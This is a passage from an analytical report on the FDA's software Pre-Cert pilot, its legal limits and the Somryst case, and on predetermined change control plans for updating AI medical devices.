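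That judgment also largely explains one of the main differences the study found. Of the 15 exempt apps that took data from outside devices, 11 were for diabetes, where apps often connect to glucose monitors. The framework did separate apps on one feature relevant to risk, since 35 of the 62 apps that might need review offered a treatment exercise or other intervention, compared with 8 of the 58 exempt ones. But the researchers found it difficult to separate treatment from monitoring, especially in mental health, where tracking symptoms can itself make people feel better. They asked the FDA for clearer definitions and worked examples. Their convenience sample was small and included six apps that made no health claims, so the percentages are weak evidence about the market as a whole.

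### The untested premise

The approach assumed that good processes lead to safe products. In its final report, the FDA listed this as the first of three "fundamental premises" of its work on appraisals. The agency had been more cautious in the Test Plan, where it described the idea that an appraisal could substitute for product information as a hypothesis. It said that a high correlation between excellence in an organization and excellence in its individual products would support the approach.

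The FDA wrote in 2022 that participants relied on KPIs connected with processes that "generate high quality products", but it published no figures showing that companies with better KPIs had better products. It did not compare any appraisal result with a device's later outcomes, such as recalls, injuries or wrong diagnoses, in its 2019 update, 2020 progress report or final report.

A convincing comparison would have been difficult because the FDA had few products to follow and no common scale for scoring their makers. The nine participants were also volunteers with good records. Even if good processes strongly affect safety, the effect would be hard to detect without badly run companies for comparison.

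Research on recalls offers some indirect evidence. *PROACTIVE-AI*, a 2026 paper on software for predicting the performance of AI medical devices, describes a study by Lee and colleagues of recalls among FDA-authorized devices. The two strongest independent predictors of a recall were a lack of clinical validation and a publicly traded manufacturer. In the 2026 paper's own model, the number of patients in clinical trials was the most important feature. That model used Lee and colleagues' data, so the two results are not fully independent.

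This fits the FDA's conclusion that a product needs its own clinical evidence. The quality of a company may still matter, since neither public ownership nor the number of trial patients measures the processes that appraisers looked at. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety, because a company that looks hard for faults and acts on them quickly may recall more products than one that ignores them.

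### Somryst, the first product in the test

The best-documented case from the pilot is Somryst, a prescription app made by Pear Therapeutics, one of the nine participants. It delivers a nine-week course of cognitive behavioral therapy to adults with chronic insomnia. In March 2020, Pear announced that it had volunteered for the first Excellence Appraisal, in May 2019, and that Somryst was the first product the FDA had reviewed in the pilot.

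Some accounts presented this as a new kind of approval. Ono and Iwasaki (2022), in *Comprehensive Analysis of Clinical Studies and Regulations of Therapeutic Applications*, wrote that Somryst was the first product cleared "under" the precertification program and that the program simplified the review. A trade publication ran the headline *FDA OK's Insomnia Treatment Through Software Pre-Cert Program*.

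Both descriptions are wrong because the FDA authorized no products through the pilot. The FDA's public database lists Somryst as a "Traditional" 510(k), received on June 26, 2019, and decided on March 23, 2020. The decision took almost nine months, so Pear didn't get a quick one in return for taking part. Pear also said in its announcement that the app had gone through the traditional route, with the pilot's review running alongside.

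Yuri Maricich, Pear's chief medical officer, described the process in Muoio's *Q&A*, an interview published the day after the company announced the clearance. Maricich had to remind Pear's staff that there was no precertification route a company could apply to. Pear completed the full ordinary submission and then did extra work for the pilot. A separate FDA group reviewed the material and made its own determination without seeing the ordinary review.

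The appraisers asked what clinical expertise had gone into the product, what data the company used to judge quality, and how those data led to changes. Engineers and product developers took part, along with the quality and regulatory staff who usually deal with regulators. Maricich found the experience very positive, though Pear stood to benefit from the program and was not a neutral judge of it.

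The FDA wanted to know whether information about a company could replace information about a product. This case is a weaker test of that idea because the appraisers used Somryst as their main example. What they learned about the company came largely from watching how it had made the product under review. An appraisal done a year earlier, around a different app, would have been more like the planned program.

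The ordinary submission also contained strong evidence about the app itself. Pear cited two randomized trials with more than 1,400 adults in total. In the smaller trial, of 303 patients, those who received the treatment still had less severe insomnia than the control group a year later. The FDA has not published what the separate group decided or which masked documents it asked for, so outsiders can't tell whether the mock package would have been enough.

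### What happened to Pear

Pear went public in late 2021 and soon ran short of money. In the third quarter of 2022, it had a net loss of $30.7 million on revenue of $4.1 million (Hagen, *Pear Therapeutics assets sold for $6M at auction after bankruptcy*, 2023). It filed for bankruptcy in April 2023 and planned to cut 170 jobs, or 92 percent of its workforce (Ravindranath, 2023). Four buyers paid about $6 million for its assets, less than its reported debt of $32 million (Axios, 2023).

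Nox Health, a sleep care company that had not been one of the nine participants, bought Somryst for $3.9 million. Nox Health (2023) announced in June that the purchase was complete.

Pear failed as a business, and none of the FDA's nine categories of KPIs covers a company's finances. Nothing in these events suggests that Somryst was unsafe or that the appraisers had misjudged how Pear made software. But an appraisal describes the people and processes in place at the time. Four years after the FDA's visit, most of those people were losing their jobs, and another company was taking over the product.

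Somryst had its own 510(k) clearance, so its authorization did not depend on the FDA's opinion of Pear, but under version 1.0 it might have. If the FDA had classed insomnia as a non-serious condition, an app that treated it would have been Type II. Pear already had two authorized products and might have qualified for Level 2, which would have let it release Somryst without review. By the time Nox Health bought Somryst, the team that made it no longer existed, and under version 1.0 the FDA might never have examined the product.

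## Why the pilot ended

The FDA said it ended the pilot because a new approach to medical software would need an act of Congress. Senators, trade groups and a well-known device lawyer had been raising the same problem since 2018. But some of the FDA's findings concern the appraisals themselves, and no change in the law would alter those findings. The closure could therefore be blamed on either the lack of a statute or the lack of evidence.

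### No power to exempt a company

Under version 1.0, a company's precertification would have determined whether some of its products needed review. Device law does not allow this. The FDA can exempt a whole type of device from 510(k) review, as it has for most Class I types, but the exemption covers everyone who makes that type, whatever their record. The FDA could not exempt one company's toenail app and make a rival file a submission for an identical one.

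The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, whose members include software developers, patient groups, medical societies and insurers, told the FDA in formal comments that the agency lacked the authority to create a precertification pathway. The coalition's chief counsel, Bradley Merrill Thompson, reviewed the FDA's existing powers and argued that none of them covered such a pathway, according to *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in "US FDA's Software Pre-Cert Program"*, a notice from his law firm, Epstein Becker Green. GE Healthcare asked more narrowly whether the FDA needed new authority to let products go on sale without review and to exempt later changes to them, according to *Industry Reiterates Concerns on FDA's Software PreCert Working Model* (Mulero, 2019).

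In June 2018 the FDA still planned to look for ways to establish the program under its existing authority. By January 2019 it accepted that it might need a new statute to carry out the whole plan. For the time being, it would run only a pilot that it believed was lawful.

### The De Novo workaround

The FDA set out the legal basis for that pilot in a companion document to version 1.0, its *Regulatory Framework*. It wanted companies to send in less with each product, but the statute still entitled it to a full set of information. The FDA planned to collect that information at different times:

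1. The FDA would appraise a company and keep the evidence in a device master file, which reviewers could consult later.
2. The company would file a "Pre-Cert De Novo Request" containing only what the file lacked. It would certify that it still followed the processes the appraisers had seen.
3. If the FDA granted the request, it would create a new device type and, for Class II, write special controls for it.
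4. Other appraised companies could then enter that type with a shorter "Pre-Cert 510(k)". Companies without an appraisal would file an ordinary 510(k).

The De Novo route suited this plan because the FDA writes the special controls, so it could include elements of the appraisal or require makers to collect data after release. The controls could also reduce the number of reviews for updates. A maker would not need a new 510(k) if the controls dealt effectively with the risks of a change and the intended use stayed the same. This was probably as close as existing law came to the freedom to update in version 1.0, though that freedom would have come from the rules for the device type rather than the maker's status.

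Several experts thought this arrangement kept the first stage within the law but might make it narrow, according to Medtech Insight's *Pre-Cert Program Will Start Off Slow With De Novo Framing*. Most devices have a predicate and so don't qualify for De Novo. Thompson told MedTech Dive, a trade news site, that the FDA had promoted precertification for essentially all software as a medical device and was now restricting it to "a very small slice". Somryst, the best-known product in the pilot's tests, was ineligible for De Novo because it had a predicate.

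The FDA does not appear to have tried the workaround in full. It explained in its FAQ that De Novo requests in the test stage would not produce special controls based on appraisals, and it ended the pilot before it got past that stage.

### Rules for one company that bind its competitors

Suppose a pilot participant makes the first app that detects early Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, and the FDA puts it in Class II. The special controls require the maker to track how often its software releases fail and to notify the FDA if it changes how it reviews code. Two years later, another company develops a similar app and uses the first one as its predicate. Because special controls apply to every device of a type, the second company must meet them too, even though it never volunteered for the pilot. The controls would also stay in force after the pilot ended, unless the FDA changed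 them.

The FDA anticipated this problem and intended to word the controls so that a company could satisfy them either through an appraisal or with data in its own 510(k). That would work well enough for a control that requires accuracy data after release. A control on how a company manages its code is harder to satisfy without an appraisal, because the company would have to submit much of what an appraiser would have asked for.

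The FDA concluded in 2022 that it could not limit De Novo classifications to the pilot. The De Novo route therefore gave it too few devices for a proper test and would have applied the experimental rules to companies outside the pilot.

### Nine participants, all of them volunteers

The pilot was also small for a legal reason. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget before it asks ten or more persons identical questions, and companies count as persons. The FDA chose nine companies, which kept the pilot under that threshold. It could have applied for approval to include more, but that would have taken longer. It could also have asked more companies different questions, but their answers would have been even harder to compare.

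The FDA could not require participants to supply anything that the law did not already demand. They volunteered a great deal of material, but the agency had difficulty combining it into consistent, repeatable methods.

Voluntary reporting would have been a particular weakness in monitoring. A participant whose KPIs worsened could have stopped sending them, and the FDA could have done little about it. In a permanent program, the agency could at least have withdrawn the company's precertification.

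### The senators' letters

In October 2018, three Democrats on the Senate health committee, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, wrote to the FDA about the pilot and questioned whether the agency had the authority to launch it. They also objected to admitting companies with no record in medical devices, letting outside organizations conduct appraisals, relying on companies to police themselves to keep their status, and reducing the review of high-risk products.

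They also raised concerns about the FDA's funding, MedTech Dive reported. Device makers pay the FDA fees when they apply, so fewer applications could mean less money. Mondaq's *Software Update*, a 2019 law firm commentary, asked how the agency would pay to analyze real-world performance data if software that needed no review brought in no fee. The question was fair because version 1.0 would have moved much of the FDA's work from the review, which brings in a fee, to the years after release.

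The FDA published version 1.0 three months after the letter, before it had replied. The table compares the senators' objections with that version.

| Objection in October 2018 | Position in version 1.0, January 2019 |
|---|---|
| The FDA may lack the authority | The full program might need a new statute, and the pilot would use De Novo |
| Companies with no record could qualify | Level 1 stayed open to companies with little or no experience |
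| Outside organizations would appraise companies | The FDA would be mainly responsible for appraisals in 2019, but still wanted to accredit outsiders later |
| Companies would police themselves | Companies would still collect their own data and send summaries, and certain events could lead to a new appraisal |
| High-risk products would get less review | The highest-risk products would still get a streamlined review at first release and after major changes |

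The FDA presented its revisions as a response to public comments, so it is uncertain how much the letter influenced them. The agency only postponed a decision on outside appraisers, and it did not change its position on inexperienced companies.

The FDA replied to the senators in June 2019. According to MedTech Dive, the agency called its effort critical for the smart oversight of a rapidly changing field. It maintained that the De Novo process gave it enough authority for the pilot, but acknowledged that it might need Congress's help to implement the program fully. The senators had asked why companies with little or no device experience should take part. Thompson thought the FDA had avoided the question and "used a bunch of flowery language" about its open-mindedness.

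The senators wrote again on October 30, 2019, and published the FDA's reply the same day. They still doubted that the program could protect the public and that the FDA had the authority to run even the pilot, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Senators Warren, Murray, and Smith Raise Further Questions About the FDA’s Oversight* (2019). Their ten-page letter contained 18 detailed questions. For example, they asked whether Congress had meant the De Novo route to support pilots "that fundamentally alter the FDA's existing method of device review and approval". They also asked why the FDA treated companies' KPIs as confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and why participants did not have to share data with a national system for evaluating health technology.

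The FDA had promised that precertification would make companies more transparent to patients and doctors, but it did not plan to publish the figures that would show whether a company still deserved its precertified status. Outsiders would have had to trust the FDA's judgment of the company.

In response to the second letter, an FDA spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the program, if it proved effective, "would require new legislation to implement". In January, the FDA had said only that the plan might need a new statute. So almost three years before it closed the pilot, the agency said publicly that it could not run the finished program under existing law. It had planned to use the phase after testing to work out what authority it needed.

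### What companies and doctors objected to

Thompson, who represented industry, was struck by how many of the senators' concerns the industry shared. AdvaMed, a trade association of device makers, supported the idea of precertification but warned in March 2019 that its promise "may not be fully realized without legislative authorization". AdvaMed also wanted the finished program to include software built into devices. Mulero reported that it asked for a firm deadline of five business days for a final decision, counted from when the FDA confirmed that it had the documents. Another trade group, the Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance, found it unclear how the FDA would deliver the benefits it had promised.

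Companies had reason to hesitate before joining the pilot, because they would face an appraisal on top of the ordinary review. Pear did extra work for its appraisal, although Scott Gottlieb, then head of the FDA, said the parallel reviews would put no additional burden on companies. The later benefit was uncertain. Lenz (2022), in *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, pointed out that a detailed appraisal report, adapted to each device, might be as much work as the software documents it replaced.

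At least one critic also said in July 2019 that the FDA had not settled whether the program would give certain companies an unfair advantage, according to Medtech Insight's *One Small Step For US FDA, But Maybe A Giant Leap* (2019). The nine participants were helping the FDA develop the appraisal, so they would probably have understood it better than later applicants.

Critics disagreed about which companies would benefit. The American Medical Association objected to giving Level 1 to companies without experience in medical software. It saw a clear risk to patients and argued that physicians would take "excellence" to mean proven performance, not just good policies. But Al-Faruque (2022) wrote in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* that newcomers were more likely to be at a disadvantage, because established companies could provide far more data for an appraisal. Both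 objections arise from newcomers' lack of past results, which meant the FDA had to either trust their processes or keep them out.

The medical association also urged the FDA to remove every reference to AI and machine learning from the plan until the agency had defined its terms, sorted such systems by risk and decided what excellence meant for their makers. The FDA kept products based on machine learning in the pilot's scope.

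### A missing statute or missing evidence

In *Digital Health Precertification*, Steve Silverman, who once ran the FDA's device compliance office, blames the law and the agency's handling of Congress. Silverman argues that the idea was good, but that the FDA had to fit it into the De Novo process and so could run only a weak pilot. The agency, he argues, consulted companies and patient groups but neglected Congress, which alone could give it the power it needed. Silverman goes too far in writing that Congress did not know about the pilot, since the same article cites the senators' 2018 letter. The sounder criticism is that the FDA designed the program before requesting the authority for it. Thompson was harsher, telling Al-Faruque that the FDA should have known from the start that the program was not feasible under its authority, and that it had wasted time and resources. Thompson also blamed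 the device industry for encouraging the agency.

Several of the pilot's weaknesses resulted from legal limits. The De Novo restriction left few devices to test, the Paperwork Reduction Act discouraged the FDA from enrolling more companies, and the agency could not require participants to report the same measures. With wider powers, it might have enrolled fifty companies, collected the same KPIs from each, and compared them with later recalls and injuries. The pilot did not establish a link between good processes and safe products, but given these limits, that is only weak evidence that no link exists.

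Lenz, a device regulation specialist who had followed the pilot from outside, was less hopeful, writing that the FDA may have confirmed that Class II devices need premarket review even when their maker has passed an appraisal that goes beyond the ordinary quality rules. This reading rests on findings that had little to do with the pilot's legal limits. The problem with short appraisal summaries came up in the retrospective test, which needed no new participants or new De Novo requests. The FDA chose to conduct the first appraisals without fixed criteria. And no statute would enable appraisers to judge a program's accuracy from its maker's processes.

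The second reading is more convincing for the exemptions. Legal limits can explain why the FDA gathered so little evidence. But with so little evidence, the FDA would not have known which products to exempt even if Congress had granted it the power to do so in September 2022.

The pilot gave more support to shorter reviews than to exemptions, since one appraisal could supply information for several devices. But the FDA had already concluded in 2019 that existing law allowed shorter reviews, at least for new device types and the products that followed them. The clearest legal barrier was therefore to the exemptions, the part of the plan with the weakest evidence.

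A new statute authorizing an experiment could still have been useful. It could have let the FDA enroll more companies, require common measures and limit any special rules to participants. The FDA would have been asking for less than permission to run the finished program, and could have defended the request more easily with the evidence it had.

### After the pilot

In 2022 the FDA called for new legislation but did not specify which powers it wanted. It said only that a new route should be flexible and based on risk, and that it could supplement the existing routes without replacing them. Jeff Shuren, the head of its device center, had pitched broader authority in 2019 under the name "Regulatory Legos". Thompson worried that the final report was leading back to that idea, which Thompson thought would give the agency "unbridled power".

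According to Silverman, the FDA passed responsibility for the concept to the Medical Device Innovation Consortium, a private organization the agency sponsors. Silverman wrote soon after the pilot ended that the FDA was not asking Congress for new authority and that Congress would not grant it without being asked. Lawmakers had other device issues to settle first, including cybersecurity, the diversity of clinical trials and the oversight of diagnostic tests.

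In July 2026, the FDA's web page on the pilot, *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Program*, still described a new approach as one that "would require a legislative change". This suggests that the FDA had not received authority to precertify companies by then. But the wording repeats the 2022 report, so it does not show that the agency had asked Congress again.

In December 2022, three months after the pilot closed, Congress authorized the FDA to approve plans for specified future changes to a device. Thompson preferred such plans to precertification, and told Al-Faruque that the agency could do much of this under existing law and had already authorized several products that way.

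## Approving future changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lists the changes a company expects to make to a device and the tests each change must pass. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the company can later make those changes without a new submission. The FDA proposed such plans for machine learning products in April 2019, three months after it published version 1.0 of precertification. At first, it intended the plans and precertification to work together.

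### From a proposal to a statute

In its 2019 discussion paper, the FDA divided a plan for future changes into two parts. The first described the changes the maker intended as the algorithm learned, and the second described how the algorithm would change while remaining safe. The FDA had already reviewed such plans for several genetic sequencing tests.

The agency relied on Pre-Cert for much of the rest. It expected the company appraisal to give some assurance about how makers developed, tested and monitored their products. Makers would also send the FDA periodic reports on their updates and their products' performance. A company in Pre-Cert might have reported on a different schedule, because the agency would already know how the company worked. *FDA's AI White Paper* (2019), from the law firm Akin Gump, suggested that the change protocol might serve as an alternative to Pre-Cert, which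 is roughly what happened.

As with Pre-Cert, the FDA warned that it might need new authority to carry out the whole proposal, but it tried the central idea without waiting for it. In February 2020 it granted De Novo authorization, including a change control plan, to the first heart ultrasound software that uses AI to guide the person holding the probe. The agency cited this device in its *AI/ML-Based Software as a Medical Device Action Plan* (2021), where it also reported hundreds of comments on the discussion paper and said it aimed to publish draft guidance that year. It published the draft in April 2023, after Congress had acted.

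Congress added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on December 29, 2022. Under this section, which is the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, a company needs no new 510(k) or premarket approval supplement for a change that is consistent with an authorized plan. The section covers devices of every kind, not only software. It sets two main conditions:

- The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't get a weak product authorized by promising to improve it.
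- A device on the 510(k) route must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after the changes.

The FDA may also require a plan to include labeling, performance requirements for the changes, and a requirement to give notice if the device stops working as intended.

Congress also limited which version of a device can serve as a predicate. A competitor may compare its own product only with the version that the FDA cleared, not with one that the maker changed under its plan. Otherwise, the competitor could base its case on a version that no reviewer had examined. The FDA later explained that a changed version can become a predicate once it has gone through its own 510(k).

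Section 515C does not mention De Novo devices. The FDA authorizes plans for these devices under the De Novo provision and expects to write special controls for the devices, which may include requirements for the plans. Those controls would also bind competitors, as under the Pre-Cert workaround. Section 515C does not provide for appraising companies.

### The guidance of 2024 and 2025

The FDA's 2023 draft, republished by the consultancy Innolitics as *2023 FDA Draft Guidance* (2023), still referred to Pre-Cert's approach of overseeing a product throughout its life. The final version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), issued on December 4, 2024, dropped that reference. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found the types of change and the required components much the same as in the draft, and considered the new title the most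 noteworthy difference because it covered all AI, not just machine learning. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, pointed to a new section on version control. In August 2024 the FDA had also published a draft extending these plans to other kinds of device.

The FDA's website lists an August 2025 version, also titled *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), as final. According to the newsletter of The FDA Group, a consultancy, the agency had removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The FDA had described the 2024 version as consistent with the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and had taken its definitions of AI and machine learning from President Biden's 2023 executive order. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) outlines the August version, and the outline matches the earlier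 version: the contents of a plan, the three review routes, the duties on labeling and quality, a flowchart and worked scenarios. The revision therefore seems to have changed the policy references but not the design of a plan.

Both versions are recommendations, and a company can propose another approach that complies with the law. But once the FDA has authorized a plan, the company has to follow it.

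### What a plan contains

A plan has three parts. In the first, the description of modifications, the maker lists each planned change, the reason for it, and the performance the device should reach afterwards. The FDA wants only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. A promise to "improve the algorithm" would be too vague, because nobody could tell whether the maker had kept it. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will carry out each update, and whether every customer will get the same version.

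The second part, the modification protocol, is the longest. For each change, it covers four subjects: data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.

Under data management, the maker explains which patients and hospitals its new data will come from and how it will establish the correct answer for each case (the reference standard). For the chest X-ray program described earlier, the reference standard might be the joint opinion of three radiologists. The maker must also show how it will keep the test data away from the developers. Test cases should generally come from different hospitals than the training cases. If the maker plans to reuse test data, the FDA asks how it will stop developers from learning too much about the data, since they could then produce a model that does well on the test but worse on patients.

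For retraining, the maker identifies which parts of the software may change and what triggers the process. The trigger could be a certain amount of new data, a fixed date, or evidence that the device's incoming data have drifted from its training data. A change to the model's architecture, such as adding layers to a neural network, needs its own justification.

For performance evaluation, the maker commits to measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria (the results a new version must achieve) before it has a new version to test. It also checks that the update has not damaged anything that was supposed to stay the same.

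The FDA wants makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the version just before it. Suppose a program detects 90 percent of tumors, and an update passes if it loses no more than two percentage points. If the maker compared each update only with the previous version, five updates could lower detection to 80 percent without any of them failing. Comparison with the original would stop the decline at 88 percent.

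The update procedures cover how the new version will reach customers, what the maker will tell them, and how the maker will monitor safety and performance. The FDA also asks whether the maker has a plan for restoring an earlier version.

The third part is the impact assessment. The maker compares the device with and without each change, describes the benefits and risks, including the risk of bias, and explains how the tests in the protocol will control those risks. The maker must then consider the changes together. For example, the maker of the X-ray program might plan to retrain it and make it compatible with a new brand of scanner. Each change could be harmless alone, but if all the new training images came from old scanners, the retrained program might do worse on images from the new scanner.

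### Which changes fit

A plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission. The maker of the X-ray program would leave out its bug fix because it could already release the fix without a new submission.

The FDA names three types of change that may be suitable. The maker can improve measured performance by retraining on the same kind of data. It can extend the device to new sources of input, such as another manufacturer's scanner, or in a limited way to new kinds of input, such as the patient's age. It can also sometimes adapt the device to a particular group within the population for which the FDA has already authorized it. The table below is based on five of the six hypothetical devices in the guidance.

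| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion software for primary care | Run on more phones whose cameras meet set specifications | Use a heat-sensing camera, or give results directly to patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retrain for patients with a particular condition at certain sites | Do the same retraining but test it against a different reference standard |
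| Assistant for shoulder ultrasound | Detect abnormalities more accurately | Claim better performance in a subgroup of children |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Detect more misplaced tubes, and work with more X-ray machines | Detect collapsed lungs as well |
| Cancer imaging system used with a drug | Find lesions faster while staying above set levels of accuracy | Use data from patients outside the intended population, or change the drug's dosing |

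All changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also expects most of them to stay within the indications for use, which describe the condition and patients the device is for. It considers most changes to the indications too hard to assess in advance. The maker of the X-ray program could therefore plan to retrain it on images from twenty more hospitals, but probably could not use the plan to offer it for children.

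The FDA was more permissive in 2019, when it thought a plan might cover some new patient populations, or a move from spotting early signs of a disease to helping with a definitive diagnosis. In the 2019 version of the feeding tube example, the software could start alerting nurses directly once its performance reached a set threshold. In the 2024 version, the FDA replaced that change with one that made the software compatible with more X-ray machines.

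The FDA also weighs a device's benefits and risks, so a change that suits one device may not suit another. It encourages makers to discuss a plan with its reviewers before submitting it, particularly for implants and devices that keep patients alive.

### Automatic and site-specific updates

The FDA's 2019 proposal was partly a response to adaptive algorithms. The agency now says it "will consider" plans for automatic updates, but regards them as more complex and recommends that makers consult it early. It also suggests limiting how far the software may change itself. None of the six devices in the guidance updates itself automatically, so the guidance gives makers little idea of what an acceptable plan for such a device would look like.

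Updates can also differ between hospitals. The maker then has to explain which local conditions justify a different version, and the labeling should describe the version each customer has. In the ventilator example, the maker retrains the software on patients with a particular disorder, checks the new recommendations against patients' outcomes, and releases the update only at the sites where it applies.

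Local versions make monitoring harder. If a hospital reports a misdiagnosis, the maker needs to know which version was running there. A hospital with few patients may also need a long time to collect enough cases to show that its version has become less accurate. The FDA acknowledges that monitoring may have to differ for local and automatic updates, but leaves the method to the maker.

### What users learn

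If a device has an authorized plan, its labeling should say so and should also say that the device uses machine learning. Users should know that they may have to install updates, and that an update may change how the device performs, what data it takes in or how they use it.

The FDA recommends that, after an update, the labeling describe the change, the data behind it, how the maker carried it out, and the device's current performance. The labeling should not mention changes that the maker has planned but not yet made, because a doctor might think the device already has them. The public summary that accompanies the FDA's authorization should outline the planned changes, the testing methods, and the performance that a new version must reach. Companies can withhold trade secrets from both.

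The FDA asks makers whether users will be able to read the new labeling before an update or opt out of the update, but does not say that makers must allow either. It also asks whether the maker will run earlier patients' data through the new version and tell anyone if the results differ in a clinically important way. A hospital might well want to know, because if a retrained program finds a nodule on last year's X-ray that the old version missed, the patient may still need treatment.

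### One device from authorization to update

The remaining example in the guidance, adapted from the FDA's 2019 paper, is software for intensive care. The software monitors a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. Its maker wants to retrain it to raise fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies. The FDA uses letters in place of the required percentages, so the numbers here are invented.

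Suppose the original version detects 90 percent of unstable episodes. Under the plan, a new version must raise significantly fewer false alarms, and its detection rate can be at most two percentage points lower than the original's. A test on a sample of patients only estimates the detection rate, so the maker must show that the whole 95 percent confidence interval lies above 88 percent.

The maker puts the plan in a separate section of the 510(k), with a title and version number. FDA reviewers examine it along with the device and may ask for revisions. If the FDA accepts the plan, it names the plan in the clearance letter. If the reviewers and the maker can't settle the problems, the FDA may still clear the device once the maker withdraws the plan.

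A year later, the maker has collected new recordings and retrained the model. It tests the new version on 2,000 unstable episodes that its developers have never seen. The model detects 1,810 of them, or 90.5 percent, with a confidence interval from 89.2 to 91.8 percent. False alarms fall by 30 percent, a statistically significant drop. The version passes, so the maker records the results, updates the labeling, informs the hospitals and releases it without having to ask the FDA first.

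The next version cuts false alarms by 40 percent but detects only 1,772 of 2,000 episodes, or 88.6 percent. That is within two points of the original, but the confidence interval runs from 87.2 to 90.0 percent, so the true rate could be too low and the version fails. The guidance has no example of a failed test, but it says the protocol should state that the maker will record the failure and not make the change. Some hospitals might accept slightly lower detection in return for far fewer false alarms. The maker could argue for that trade in a new 510(k), but can't make it under the plan.

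As an exception, the maker may repeat the test if it investigates and finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan. A corrupted file of test recordings would presumably qualify.

A third version has the same detection and false alarm rates as the second, but the maker notices that it can also predict instability and wants to advertise the device as predicting emergencies. The plan includes no method for testing predictions, and the claim would change the indications for use, so the maker needs a new submission. In 2019 the FDA suggested that it might review only a revised plan in this situation.

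### Departing from the plan

If a maker releases a significant change that is not in its plan, or makes a planned change by a different method, it has probably broken the law. The FDA would generally consider the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", the legal terms for products that a company may not sell. The agency can go to court to seize such devices or stop their sale.

Even a well-meant departure from the protocol can require a new submission. In the ventilator example, the maker retrains the software as planned but has to use a different reference standard from the one specified. Although the change was on the list, the FDA requires a new submission because the maker has replaced the test the agency agreed to.

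A maker can skip a planned change or submit it for ordinary review instead. It generally needs new authorization from the FDA to alter the plan itself. The shorter Special 510(k) may be enough when well-established methods exist for evaluating the alteration.

### How a plan differs from precertification

Both approaches let a company release some significant changes without review, but they rely on different evidence.

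| | Precertification (version 1.0) | Change control plan |
|---|---|---|
| What the FDA trusts | The company's processes, culture and record | A test procedure for one device |
| Fixed in advance | The company's level, the product's risk type and a monitoring plan | The changes, the methods and the results that a new version must achieve |
| Check before an exempt change | The company's own tests, by methods it chooses | The company's own tests, by methods the FDA has reviewed |
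| Check afterwards | Trends and summaries that the company sends to the FDA | The company's monitoring and records, which the FDA can inspect |
| New products | Some could go on sale without review | Ordinary review rules apply |

A plan avoids the main weakness of a company appraisal, which could not show how accurate a particular product was. Under a plan, reviewers have seen clinical evidence for the device itself, and every later version must meet a numerical standard. The exemption also covers only changes to a particular device, rather than everything a favored company makes, so it fits more easily into device law.

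Under a plan, the maker of the hypothetical stroke program could retrain it repeatedly without review as long as each version passed, whereas version 1.0 of Pre-Cert would have required a review after every major change. But a plan doesn't cover changes that nobody foresaw, while a company with Level 2 precertification could have released a major change to a Type II product a month after thinking of it.

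The FDA calls compliance with its quality rules "essential" for anyone using a plan and warns that failure could put patients at serious risk. But its power to refuse a plan over quality violations depends on the type of premarket review. In a premarket approval, it must refuse the plan if the maker's methods or facilities break the rules, while in a 510(k), it may generally refuse only if the violations are substantially likely to present a serious risk to health. A company with a mediocre quality system could therefore get a plan authorized for a moderate-risk device and then be responsible for testing its own updates.

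### Relying on the maker's own tests

The main objection to the plans is that a company with a commercial interest in releasing an update decides whether the update has passed, without the FDA seeing the results first. In a later submission for the same device, the maker should summarize its changes, but the FDA does not intend to judge again whether changes that followed the plan were adequate. The 2024 guidance also has no general requirement for the periodic reports that the agency expected in 2019.

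The FDA responds that it does the review earlier. It examines the methods and acceptance criteria before the maker can use them, and authorizes the plan only if it finds that the device, including each planned change, meets the usual legal standard. The maker must then produce the same information it would otherwise have submitted and keep it under the quality rules. An FDA investigator can ask for those records, and a maker that ignored a failed test would risk having its product taken off the market.

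The answer is fairly persuasive, because companies also supply the test results in an ordinary 510(k). A plan also prevents the maker from looking at the results and then choosing the measure that makes them look best, which it could do in an ordinary submission. But under a plan, the FDA no longer reviews the results before release. Suppose the new version of the intensive care software passes overall but misses more emergencies in patients with pacemakers. A reviewer might notice this in a 510(k) and ask about it. Under the plan, the maker could release the version unless the protocol had set a separate standard for those patients. The FDA asks makers which high-risk groups they will test separately, but someone has to think of the right groups in advance.

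Allowing repeated attempts is another weakness. A version of the software whose true detection rate is exactly 88 percent should fail the test described above, but it would have about a 2.5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the maker trained ten such versions and tested each on fresh data, the chance that at least one would pass is about 22 percent. The FDA could limit this by requiring the protocol to specify the number of attempts allowed, or by requiring a stricter test after each failure. In its guidance, the FDA asks about the repeated use of test data but sets no limit on attempts.

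Monitoring after release could catch some of these mistakes, but in late 2025 the FDA was still asking the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use and what should trigger a response, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. Until the FDA settles those questions, much depends on the maker's decisions, such as which recordings to exclude from a test or whether a failure had an unrelated cause. A reviewer reading a 510(k) could question those decisions before the update reached any patient, but under a plan, an investigator might not see them until an inspection long afterwards.

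## How AI medical devices are updated in practice

Makers of AI medical devices seldom retrain them. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traced successive versions of each device through the FDA's authorization documents up to July 2023. Of 416 devices, 101 had received at least one update, but the makers of only six reported retraining the algorithm on new data.

### Six retrained devices

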